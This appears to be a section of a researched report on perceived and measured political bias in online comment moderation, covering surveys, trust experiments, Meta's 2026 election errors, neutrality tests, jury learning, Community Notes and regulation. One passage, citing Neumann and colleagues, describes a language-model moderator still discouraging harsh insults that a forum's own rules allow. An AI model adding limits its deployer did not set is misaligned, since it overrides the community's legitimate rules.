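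### What a commenter can see

Commenters also see a lopsided sample of a site's moderation decisions. Suppose supporters of A and supporters of B each post 100 abusive comments that break the rules, and the software removes 80 from each group. A supporter of A hears about deletions from friends on her own side who lost comments. She can also read the 20 comments from B's supporters that the software missed, but not the 80 it removed. What she sees suggests that the site protects B, while a supporter of B has equally good evidence that it protects A.

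Sites often don't explain their decisions, so people come up with their own explanations. In *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned*, West (2018) surveyed 519 people whose posts or accounts a platform had moderated and studied their folk theories, or their own ideas of how moderation works. When someone's political comment has just disappeared, an obvious explanation is that the site is hostile to their politics.

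Real errors make theories of bias more convincing. When YouTube deleted comments because they contained a Chinese phrase, the people who wrote them correctly saw that something had gone wrong, though they may have misjudged the motive.

### Political arguments on a knitting site

*Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (Shen, Yoder and colleagues, 2018) compared perceived bias with measured bias in Big Issues Debate, a group on Ravelry, the website for knitters. The group was mostly liberal, and its conservative members often accused the moderators of bias. The researchers collected 350,376 posts by 3,320 users from 2007 to 2017 and found that unpopular opinions had only a negligible effect on moderation.

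The group was unusually open about moderation. In almost all cases, moderators crossed out the offending words but left them readable, and were expected to give a reason. People still complained. Most moderated users accepted that they had broken a rule, but said that similar posts by other people had been left alone. The rules included "Behave civilly", which is vague enough that a moderator could apply it selectively and a commenter could feel sure of having followed it. The study had no comparison group in which removals were hidden, so the openness may have reduced suspicion without ending it.

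To measure bias, Shen and colleagues classified users as holding majority or minority views by how often others clicked "agree" or "disagree" on their posts. They used software to sort sentences into ten types and identified the three most closely associated with moderation, including curt exclamations and dismissive questions. The odds of moderation were 5.7 times as high for minority-view users as for majority-view users, after controlling for how much a post used these three types and how often its author had recently been moderated.

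The researchers still call the bias small and say that users often exaggerate it. They base this on a Cohen's d of 0.13, which is small by the usual standards. Cohen's d divides the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual results, and it tends to be small when an event is rare. Suppose moderators act on 3 in 1,000 posts by majority-view users. An odds ratio of 5.7 then means about 17 in 1,000 for minority-view users, and d is about 0.14, close to the reported figure. Most conservative posts would survive, but a conservative who posted 1,000 times would be moderated about 17 times instead of 3, so that person's complaint doesn't seem exaggerated.

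The moderators may not have caused the whole gap, because they judged posts that other users had flagged. If each opponent who reads a rude post has a 2 percent chance of flagging it, a post read by 50 opponents has a 64 percent chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 10 percent for a post read by five. A rude post from the minority would then be more than six times as likely as one from the majority to reach a moderator, even a perfectly fair one. Moderation software that depends on user reports would have the same problem. The three sentence types are also a crude measure of rudeness, so the minority's posts may have been ruder in ways the study missed.

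Minority-view users also wrote more posts per person, probably because they had more opponents to answer. Shen and colleagues suggest that people who feel outnumbered by other users may come to feel that the moderators are against them too.

### Surveys by party

Most surveys on this subject are American. The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, has repeatedly asked whether social media platforms intentionally censor political views they find objectionable. Fortune's *72% of Americans Say Facebook and Twitter Actively Censor Political Views* (2018) reported that 85 percent of Republicans and 62 percent of Democrats thought so in 2018. Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) put the figures at 90 and 59 percent in 2020. These groups include independents who lean towards each party.

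The share of all adults who thought so was 73 percent in 2020. MediaPost's *Pew Finds Republicans And Democrats Agree On Something* reports that it had risen to 83 percent by 2024. Republicans can't account for all of that rise. If they make up a little under half of adults, a change of mind by every remaining Republican would have added less than five points, so many Democrats, or people who lean towards neither party, must have become more suspicious.

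The question doesn't cover which side the platforms favour, and someone who approves of removing racist posts might also answer yes. In Pew's 2018 survey, which did cover this, 64 percent of Republicans said that technology companies supported liberal views over conservative ones, but only 16 percent of Democrats thought the companies favoured conservatives. The hostile media effect alone would probably produce closer figures.

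Politicians may explain part of the difference. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) argues that what partisan leaders say about moderation both reflects public opinion and shapes it. Republican leaders were complaining loudly about platforms in those years.

More recent surveys show distrust among both Republicans and Democrats, though their questions differ slightly. St. Aubin (2026), in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power*, reports that about seven in ten adults think social media companies have too much political power, compared with 55 percent for news organisations. Republicans and Democrats largely agree about the social media companies, according to *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026). In another Pew report that year, *How Americans think about censorship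 of news in the U.S.*, substantial shares of adults said these companies intentionally keep news from the public.

### Trust in software and in human moderators

A site accused of political bias might hope that people will trust software more than staff because software seems neutral. Facebook seems to have reasoned this way in 2016, after a former worker told Gizmodo that staff routinely kept conservative news out of its "trending" section. Facebook said it had found no evidence of bias but would change the section to rely less on human judgement, according to *When do we care about political neutrality?*, a study of how people react to such accusations.

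Experiments offer limited support for this hope. In an April 2020 experiment reported in *Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021), 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal saw a social media post containing either profanity or hate speech, followed by a notice that a moderator had removed it. The moderator was either a person, called John in the American version, or an algorithm called ModerHate. Some notices gave no reason beyond a breach of the rules, some linked to the site's guidelines, and others named the specific offence.

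People rated the human and the algorithm about equally for fairness, legitimacy and trust. When the notice gave no specific reason, they considered the algorithm slightly more transparent (4.90 against 4.66 on a seven-point scale). That difference disappeared when the notice named the offence.

How fair people thought a removal was depended more on the removed post than on the moderator. Americans rated the removal of hate speech 1.24 points fairer than the removal of profanity. People who agreed with a post rated its removal as less fair, by 0.13 points for each point of agreement, or nearly 0.8 points across the whole agreement scale. Someone who shares the opinion in a deleted comment may therefore consider the deletion unfair regardless of who made it.

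When the moderator was an algorithm, linking to the guidelines, as many sites do, slightly lowered the perceived fairness of the outcome (by 0.28 points) and trust (by 0.26) compared with giving no reason. The drop in fairness disappeared when the moderator was human. Naming the offence made the process seem more transparent but didn't make the decision seem fairer.

In *Can AI Enhance People's Support for Online Moderation*, Wojcieszak, Thakur and colleagues (2021) found a clearer preference for humans over AI. They ran six experiments with 6,728 participants in three countries. Participants considered humans more just in every type of task except recommending news, although the researchers had expected AI to do better. Participants were also no more open to political information that challenged their views when it came from AI.

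The results may differ partly because Gonçalves and colleagues chose plainly profane or hateful posts, which left little reason to doubt the algorithm. Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022), in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?*, tested the effect of ambiguity directly. Nearly 400 people spent two days on a simulated social network for sharing pictures of food, where they saw a harassing comment that a moderator had dealt with. The comment was either clearly abusive or ambiguous, and the site attributed the decision to other users, attributed it to AI or gave no source.

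When a comment was clearly abusive, people trusted all three moderators about equally. When it was ambiguous, they had more doubts about the AI's decision and about whether the system served all users, according to Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*. The food site had no political arguments, but political comment sections contain many ambiguous remarks, so people would probably doubt an AI moderator there too.

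In *Something's Fishy About It*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied the setting closest to a political comment section. In their study, 384 people looked at a news website where either AI or a person had removed some comments. The remaining comments either agreed or disagreed with the participant's own opinion. Participants suspected the AI of political motives more than they suspected the human moderator when the remaining comments disagreed with them, and also when the site gave no explanation. A real explanation reduced suspicion of the AI but not of the human.

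Platforms can also be open by letting users influence the software. In *When AI moderates online content*, Molina and Sundar (2022) asked 676 Americans to judge decisions about hate speech and suicidal messages, telling them that AI, a human or both had made the decisions. Some participants could also give the system feedback. Overall, people trusted the AI as much as the human, and the chance to give feedback increased trust by making people feel they had more control. Penn State reported that participants who added their own terms to the AI's list of suspicious words trusted it as much as a human editor.

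The finding of equal trust is less certain than the total sample size suggests. The study split participants across 18 combinations of moderator, openness and decision, with about 38 people in each, so it could have missed modest differences. People might also feel differently about a list of forbidden words if their political opponents had been adding to it.

### Conservatives, liberals and AI

Politics affected the results of some of these experiments, but not always in the same direction. In a companion paper, Molina and Sundar found that conservatives were more likely to trust AI moderation. So were people who generally distrusted others, apparently because they thought machines were accurate and free from ideology, according to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*. Experienced technology users trusted it less because they doubted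 machines could detect nuance.

*Factors related to user perceptions of artificial intelligence (AI)-based content moderation* (2023) found that liberals viewed AI moderation more favourably than conservatives did. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* compared algorithms with contractors, expert panels and juries of users, but its results on political affiliation were inconclusive. Some participants assumed the experts would be liberal, and several said a platform would choose moderators to suit its politics.

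These results may differ because participants had different alternatives in mind. Molina and Sundar told people they were testing a system still in development. A conservative who distrusts Facebook's staff might prefer an unknown machine to them, but have no more faith in a machine that Facebook built. An experiment could test this by describing the same software as the work of different companies.

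Newer research has mostly been about fact-checks, which label a post instead of removing it. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) reports that in experiments in two countries, AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about the same to both. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 291 American adults and found that trust depended on how much the display brought to mind favourable ideas about machines. A site therefore can't assume that the words "moderated by AI" will reassure everyone, and they may reassure one side more than the other.

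### Meta's errors in the 2026 elections

In autumn 2026, Meta blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on a president's campaign, a protest movement and a candidate for the US Senate. These cases show how people can come to see errors as bias. Most of them involved whole accounts or the sharing of posts, so they are weak evidence of how often Meta's software misjudges a comment.

On 10 October, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also pointed to comments that called Bolsonaro a future prisoner ("futuro presidiário"), which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "future president", as Wallace reports. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo then reported that Meta staff had acknowledged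 in internal messages that the company had restricted Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's.

The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures for the court, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won the election on 25 October with 51.8 percent of valid votes. By early November the court hadn't decided whether to fine Meta.

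Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which undermined Meta's technical explanation. The strength of that argument depends partly on the number of errors. If ten independent errors fell on two candidates at random, at least eight would hit the same candidate about 11 percent of the time. With 100 errors, an 80–20 split would be extremely unlikely. But the errors may not have been independent, since one faulty rule can restrict many posts at once. One campaign may also have posted more, or attracted more reports from opponents.

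Even if the technical explanation is correct and nobody at Meta intended to hurt Lula, Meta may still have treated the candidates unequally. If the software wrongly restricted a larger share of his acceptable posts than of Bolsonaro's, it was biased under the separation definition, which requires equal error rates. Lula's supporters could therefore be right that he was treated unequally, even if they were wrong to think Meta intended it.

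The second case began on 17 October, when Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. The organisers said the account was down for about 90 minutes at the height of the events and they couldn't get into it for several more hours. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles and posts.

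Both explanations could be true, and Meta may have learned more overnight. But anyone who already suspected political motives now had a second reason to doubt the company. A protest group's account is also likely to be busy on the day of its protest. If high activity did trigger the suspension, the rule would tend to hit political movements when they most need to reach people, whatever their politics.

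In the third case, Meta wrongly took down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida. Again it blamed errors in its systems.

Some Meta employees think such mistakes are likely to continue. According to Dupré, they told the Guardian in November that layoffs had left "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. They also said the AI systems struggled with nuance, particularly outside English. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that some also suggested opaque AI systems could obscure contentious decisions. The article cites Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship and recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026.

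The monthly average rose from about 18 to about 110. Some of the increase may have occurred because more people reported their cases to the group. The totals also don't show how many accounts had broken a rule or which side they were on.

Meta told the Guardian that the same rules apply to everyone and that "any claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy are baseless". It also repeated that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people, but that doesn't show whether they make more mistakes against one political side than another. To answer the accusation in Brazil, Meta would have to publish the number of wrongful restrictions for each candidate and how much each had posted.

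### Self-censorship, disbelief and official inquiries

Some people respond to moderation by saying less. The study of politically biased Reddit moderators found that users posted less about politics after moderators removed their comments. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), another study of behaviour after removals, found the strongest self-censorship when the removal came from a shared moderator-team account. People may find an anonymous institution more discouraging than a program or a named person. The study also found that an elaborate explanation could backfire when the violation was serious.

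Some people who post less after a removal may have learned the rules rather than lost trust in the site. Moderation can also encourage people to speak. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a survey study of opinions that people keep to themselves online, cites earlier research in which users were more willing to join a political community if it had moderators. The study's starting hypothesis was that active moderation would particularly help people with minority opinions, because they have more reason to fear attack.

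There is less evidence that people leave a site because they think its moderation is politically biased. Gonçalves and colleagues cite a 2012 study of Wikipedia that found automated moderation tools were a likely cause of falling participation, but the editors weren't necessarily objecting to political bias. They also cite research showing that people who consider moderation fair later break fewer rules. If so, a site that loses its users' trust may end up with more abuse to remove.

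Some people also reject removals that are correct. In the survey by Appel and colleagues, most Republicans called the removal of false headlines censorship, and 27 percent were willing to report such headlines as harmful, compared with 49 percent of Democrats. On a platform that relies on reports, Democrats would have more influence over which false stories moderators review. Republicans who noticed this could conclude that the platform was biased, even though their own reluctance to report contributed to the imbalance.

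Perceived bias has also led to government action. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, asked people how platforms had "denied or degraded" their access to services because of what they said or whom they supported. Macpherson describes the request as part of a wider effort by the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission and the Justice Department against what Trump administration officials call a "censorship cartel". She expected hundreds or thousands of anecdotes, many anonymous, that FTC staff probably couldn't verify.

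Such accounts can help investigators find real errors, as users' complaints did when YouTube deleted the Chinese phrases. But people who consider their treatment fair have little reason to write to the FTC. In 1985, Vallone and colleagues raised the same problem about complaints to the press, because satisfied partisans seldom make themselves heard. A thousand complaints from conservatives and a hundred from liberals could mean that platforms treat conservatives worse, or that ten times as many conservatives heard about the request and answered it.

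## What neutral moderation could mean and how designs attempt it

Sites often answer accusations of bias by saying they are neutral. Meta, for example, says the same rules apply to everyone. People can accept that claim and still call a site unfair, because a site can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

### Four kinds of neutrality

Suppose one user writes "Democrats are too stupid to vote" and another writes "Republicans are too stupid to vote". A site that ignores viewpoint will treat both comments the same way, because they differ only in their target. It can remove both or publish both, since either choice ignores viewpoint.

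A site could instead promise to use the same procedure for everybody, but that can still produce unequal results, even if nobody running the site takes a side. Suppose a forum removes any comment that three readers report, and that 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans read each comment. If each reader has a 5 percent chance of reporting an insult to their own party and never reports an insult to the other party, the forum will remove an insult to Democrats 77 percent of the time and an insult to Republicans 8 percent of the time.

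Neutrality can also mean equal outcomes, a standard called independence in the audits. Suppose each party's supporters post 10,000 comments. In 300 of them, Republicans call Democrats too stupid to vote, and in 100, Democrats say the same of Republicans. A site that removes all 400 insults removes 3 percent of Republicans' comments and 1 percent of Democrats'. It could equalise the rates by leaving up 200 of the insults aimed at Democrats, but it would then treat the same insult differently depending on which party it targeted.

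Finally, a neutral decision might be one that both sides can accept. In American surveys, Democrats want platforms to remove more than Republicans do, so many Republicans may find it excessive to remove both comments, and many Democrats may find it negligent to publish both. People who agree that the site should treat the two comments alike can still disagree about what to do with them.

### Whether a neutral classifier is possible

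A common argument is that no classifier can be neutral, because classifiers learn from people's labels, people label comments differently depending on their politics, and any way of combining those labels favours somebody. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue similarly in *Jury Learning* that no classifier can make every user happy, so designers have to choose whose views it represents.

Automated moderation depends on human judgement, though not always through training labels. Classifiers like Perspective learn from comments that people have labelled. A filter that blocks ten listed slurs has no training labels, but someone chose the slurs. A language model can apply a site's written rule without any labels from that site, but someone wrote the rule, and the model learned what "insult" means from other people's text and feedback.

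Labels differ by politics more on some questions than on others. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly to swearing in YouTube comments, but their verdicts on comments about abortion matched barely more often than they would by chance.

The claim about combining labels is only partly right. Suppose a site has 70 Democratic raters and 30 Republican ones, and 80 percent of each party's supporters would remove an insult to their own party, while 30 percent would remove an insult to the other.

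| Rule for removal | Insult to Democrats | Insult to Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | Remove (65% in favour) | Keep (45%) |
| Majority, with each party weighted equally | Remove (55%) | Remove (55%) |
| Majority within each party | Keep (80% and 30%) | Keep (30% and 80%) |

A simple majority rule for combining labels favours the larger party, while the other two rules treat the parties alike. But one of those two removes both comments and the other keeps both, so choosing between them means siding with people who want more moderation or people who want less. Balancing the parties also doesn't help groups that don't divide evenly between them, such as transgender people.

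A defender of neutral moderation can reply that rules should be narrow enough for almost everyone to agree on how to apply them. Some evidence supports this. Experienced labellers agreed much more about profanity and threats than about toxicity, and Democrats and Republicans performed similarly at identifying political tweets once they had a written definition. Even someone who dislikes a rule against calling people stupid can see that both of the comments above break it.

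Narrow rules allow a lot of hostility, including most sarcasm and any politely worded demand to take away people's rights. Choosing the rules is also a political decision, since a list of banned insults can be easy to apply and still omit the ones that one side minds most. The impossibility argument is therefore strong against the hope of a classifier that everyone accepts, but much weaker against the more modest aim of treating the same remark about two parties the same way.

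### Swapping the parties

A site can test for that more modest aim by swapping the parties in real comments. It might copy 500 comments that mention a party, exchange the party names in the copies, and compare the verdicts. Suppose 40 pairs get different verdicts. If the software treated the attack on Democrats more harshly in 20 pairs and the attack on Republicans more harshly in the other 20, it is erratic but doesn't favour a party. A split of 35 to 5 would be strong evidence of a slant. Fasching and Lelkes similarly changed only the group's name in their template sentences.

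The party-swap test is easy to run and doesn't require agreement about which comments should be removed. But some comments aren't equivalent after the swap. "Republicans want to restrict abortion" becomes false, or at least misleading, when "Democrats" replaces "Republicans", so a rule against false claims should treat the two versions differently. Software could also pass the test while being equally bad at judging comments about both parties.

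Swapping names also misses bias triggered by word choice. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten language models on political questions worded in each side's preferred terms. The models' stances moved by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale when only the contested terms changed, and by 1.14 points when the question's premise changed. The study measured opinions rather than moderation decisions, but a site could reasonably check whether its software treats a comment about "illegal aliens" differently from the same comment about "undocumented immigrants".

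### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues address the problem by letting the site choose whose judgements count. They trained a model to predict how individual labellers would rate comments they had never seen. The site then specifies a jury, such as six Democrats and six Republicans. The software picks labellers who fit the description, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this for many juries of the same make-up and takes the middle result, so that one unusual jury has little influence. It can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict, so a moderator could see whether a decision depended on one party.

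Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-white members and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary members found among the people who labeled a large toxicity dataset. The juries changed the verdict on 14 percent of comments. The model used to predict individual ratings was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional classifier.

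The 14 percent figure shows that the choice of jury matters, but it can't show that the new verdicts were better, because there is no correct answer apart from what some group of people thinks. The method also requires a site to know each labeller's politics and keep their individual ratings. A site could favour one party by giving it more seats, although readers could see this if the site published the make-up of its juries.

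### Approval from both sides

Some systems look for material approved by people who usually disagree with each other. *Bridging Systems* (2023) calls this diverse approval. A simple version, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), scores each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. A comment approved by 90 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans would score 20, and one approved by half of each party would score 50.

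X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, the notes that users write under misleading posts. The method, set out in *Birdwatch* (2022), doesn't ask people for their party. It works out from their past ratings who tends to disagree with whom, and predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is a baseline, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is regardless of the rater's viewpoint. f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that usually resembles the left-right political spectrum. Their product raises the predicted rating when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. X displays a note if i_n is high enough, with a cut-off of 0.40 in the basic version.

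Suppose 95 percent of raters are left-wing and the rest are right-wing. Note A seems helpful to 90 percent of left-wing raters and 10 percent of right-wing raters, while Note B seems helpful to 80 percent of each side. Overall, 86 percent of raters find A helpful and 80 percent find B helpful. X's earlier rule displayed notes that at least 84 percent of raters found helpful, so it would have displayed only A. If left-wing raters are at 1 on the line and right-wing raters are at −1, the baseline is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous, then Note A's ratings fit an i_n of 0.2 and an f_n of 0.4, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1. Note B's ratings fit an i_n of 0.5 and an f_n of 0, so the new rule displays only B.

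X made the change on 28 February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes from before and after. Contributors became less neatly divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 percent. Independent evaluators rated the later notes more helpful on average, but they judged only 160 notes, and the difference could be due to chance. The platform also changed in other ways during those months, so the new rule may not have caused all of these differences.

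The main drawback is that most notes never appear. Bertani and colleagues cite research finding that only about 13 percent of posts with at least one note have a note on display, and that displayed notes arrive 26 hours after the post on average. Half of all reposting happens within about six hours. According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), 30.2 percent of displayed notes eventually disappeared, more often when the post was by a left-leaning user.

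People also disagree about more than left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second division, which they interpret as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that also barely divided raters on trust, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most on trust. A note that Democrats and Republicans both accept can therefore stay hidden because people who trust institutions, or people who distrust them, reject it. Some of those notes may just have been less helpful. But *Community Notes* (2025) raises the related concern that bridging may neglect claims that people can check but still dispute.

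This makes bridging a poor way to decide which comments to delete. "Abortion should be illegal in every state" won't win approval from both sides however politely someone phrases it. Bridging is better suited to choosing which comments to show first.

Jigsaw added what it calls bridging scores to Perspective. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) lists seven qualities that they measure: nuance, compassion, personal story, reasoning, curiosity, affinity and respect. The scores are based on a comment's text, not on whether political opponents approve of it.

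*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the scores in a six-month experiment around the 2024 US election. For each of 9,386 people, a browser extension either changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X using one of five methods or left it unchanged. Across all five methods, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Promoting comments and posts with high bridging scores had no clear effect. Promoting them while demoting toxic ones reduced an index of polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, a very small change. The experiment didn't establish that this worked better than promotion alone.

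People in the experiment spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly with two methods that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The experiment measured people's feelings towards the other party, not whether they considered the ranking fair. The bridging scores are part of Perspective, so sites that want to use them will need a replacement after Perspective closes.

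### Written rules and a second chance

A language model prompted with a site's policy could make moderation more neutral in procedure, because everyone can see the rule if the site publishes it. But *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that models are sensitive to how a prompt is structured and formatted, so two sites with the same policy could get different verdicts on the same comment because one of them used bullet points.

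Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, explain that a model also has instructions from its developer, which take priority over a customer's. A forum that allows harsh insults to politicians might therefore find that the model still discourages them. They also worry that volunteer moderators will lose their knowledge of a community if they stop applying its rules, and that communities will rewrite rules to suit what a model can apply. These are arguments rather than measurements, but they support keeping people involved in difficult cases. Neumann and colleagues go further and say that models should only assist human decisions, because software can't take responsibility for them.

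The model can also give people a chance to rewrite a comment before anyone else sees it, as Respectify does. In a Twitter experiment, *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021), people who saw a prompt to reconsider an offensive tweet cancelled it 9 percent of the time and revised it 22 percent of the time. Only 37 percent of the revisions were less offensive, so the prompt stopped or softened about 17 percent of the tweets. People who received prompts posted 6 percent fewer offensive tweets overall. The benefit is modest, but someone whose comment is wrongly flagged loses only a few seconds if they can post anyway.

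Designs differ in how far they let commenters ignore the AI's advice. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) describes a system for software developers that explains what is offensive about a comment and suggests milder versions. The commenter can keep the original, but the system then alerts the moderators and may hide the comment by default. *LLMs for online discussion moderation*, a proposal on the LessWrong forum, would give commenters a limited number of "override points" for publishing against the model's advice. They could also stake money on a human moderator agreeing with them. Nobody seems to have tested this proposal, and betting would favour people with money to spare. But a site could learn a lot about its false flags by looking at which verdicts people spent points or staked money to override.

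### Filters that readers control

The LessWrong proposal also includes an option to publish every comment. A model would score each comment for qualities such as politeness and logic, and readers would set their own thresholds for what they see. Both "too stupid to vote" comments would stay up, and a reader who dislikes insults could hide them. In principle this comes closest to a system that all sides could accept, because nobody has to use somebody else's threshold.

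In practice, few people change the settings. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two experiments on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the first, Nextdoor hid some offensive comments by default and offered a switch to show them. People used the switch in under 1 percent of the cases where they saw it, so the site's default almost always stayed in place.

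That filter acted only after somebody reported a comment, and it reduced views of offensive comments by only 12 percent. The second filter hid posts and comments that scored 0.70 or more on Perspective's toxicity scale as soon as people wrote them. It reduced views of offensive posts by 95 percent. People didn't visit more, write more or write fewer offensive things in either experiment. Grüning and Katsaros didn't examine politics, so the hidden comments may have come more from one political side.

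Hiding a comment without telling its author avoids a confrontation but encourages suspicions of secret censorship. It may also teach people less. Grüning and Katsaros cite a Facebook study in which people who were told that Facebook had removed their comment were less likely to post similar ones later, while hiding comments had no measurable effect.

### Meta removes less automatically

A site can also reduce false flags by raising its threshold. Meta did this in January 2025. Its filters had looked for violations of any kind, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that they would focus on illegal and severe ones, and that Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported them. The filters would also need much higher confidence before removing content. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off and said that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

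At the time, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta turned off some systems that made too many errors and raised the thresholds of others. The table shows what it reported afterwards. Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that went to rule-breaking material.

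| Period | Mistakes | Prevalence on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes down by half | Bullying up from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%; violent and graphic content up from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% |
| April–June 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Violent and graphic content up |
| July–September 2025 | Over 90% of removals correct on Facebook, over 87% on Instagram | Bullying up; violent and graphic content up |
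| October–December 2025 | Rate steady, apart from a brief bug that more than doubled false positives | Violent and graphic content down from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | About 91% of removals correct on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | Violent and graphic content up to 0.20–0.21% |

Fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean better software. If 15 percent of Meta's removals are wrong, it makes 150 mistakes when it removes 1,000 items and 75 when it removes 500. Meta's *False Positive Volume* page notes that more removals produce more mistakes even when precision is stable. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals fell by as much as 50 percent, so removing less may account for much of the early improvement.

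Accuracy may also have improved somewhat. The first worldwide figures, in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), imply that about one removal in ten was wrong, at the better end of the earlier estimate. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company's own reviewers label a sample of removals to produce these figures, and a third person decides when two disagree. Outsiders can't check whether they would have chosen the same labels.

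The clearest evidence of a downside is in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), which attributes the rise in violent content to the changes that reduced mistakes. Violent content then fell after Meta adjusted its automatic detection, which fits that explanation. Other increases are harder to interpret. Meta attributed those in July–September 2025 largely to changes in how its reviewers labelled samples, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest one to real-world events.

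The figures are less informative about political comments. Meta loosened its hate speech rules at the same time, so a comment that broke only the old rules no longer counts as harmful. The digital rights organisation SMEX argues that the reported stability probably doesn't reflect what is happening on the platforms. The bullying figure also leaves out any case that requires a deeper understanding of context, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, and many political insults require it.

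None of these reports gives error rates for each political side, so the change may have made Meta's moderation less biased, more biased or neither. Waiting for users to report posts could introduce bias if one side reports more readily. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told reporters that he was more worried about Meta waiting for reports of bullying and harassment than about the end of its fact-checking programme, according to Fortune (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation thought that less automation and more staff for appeals should in theory reduce censorship, but condemned the looser rules on hate speech.

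### Appeals and random checks

EFF later recommended that companies regularly audit their systems for bias, that people decide all appeals, and that users be able to explain the context of what they wrote. Software lacks context more often than anything else, so an appeal could restore a comment that quotes a slur to condemn it.

Appeals only correct mistakes that somebody complains about. Suppose a site wrongly removes 200 comments from each side, and 30 percent of the affected commenters on side A appeal but only 10 percent on side B. If every appeal succeeds, A is left with 140 wrongful removals and B with 180, so the result is unequal even though the filter and the appeals team were both fair. Human reviewers may also be biased, as the studies of Reddit moderators suggest.

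A site can avoid the first problem by having people check a random sample of removals as well as those that authors contest. It can reduce the second by hiding the author's name and using reviewers from both parties. Both measures take staff time, which many sites adopted moderation software to save.

### What the law requires

A 2021 Texas law tries to require viewpoint neutrality by forbidding social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users to remove or demote posts because of the views they express. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered it together with a Florida law that also restricted moderation. The court returned both cases to the lower courts, which hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that platforms exercise their own freedom of speech when they choose what to include in a feed, and that a state can't override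 those choices to create a better balance of views. In November 2024, the appeals court sent the Texas case back to the trial court to work out which services and functions the law affects.

A court enforcing such a law would also have to decide what counts as a viewpoint. Removing both "too stupid to vote" comments treats the parties alike. But in *Matal v. Tam* (2017), a trademark case, the Supreme Court treated a ban on disparaging any group as viewpoint discrimination. On that reading, removing both comments would discriminate against people who want to be offensive, and a neutral platform would have to publish them.

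The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates moderation procedure. A company that removes a user's comment must give its reasons and say whether it used automation. Platforms, except small businesses, must also give users at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. Users can take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

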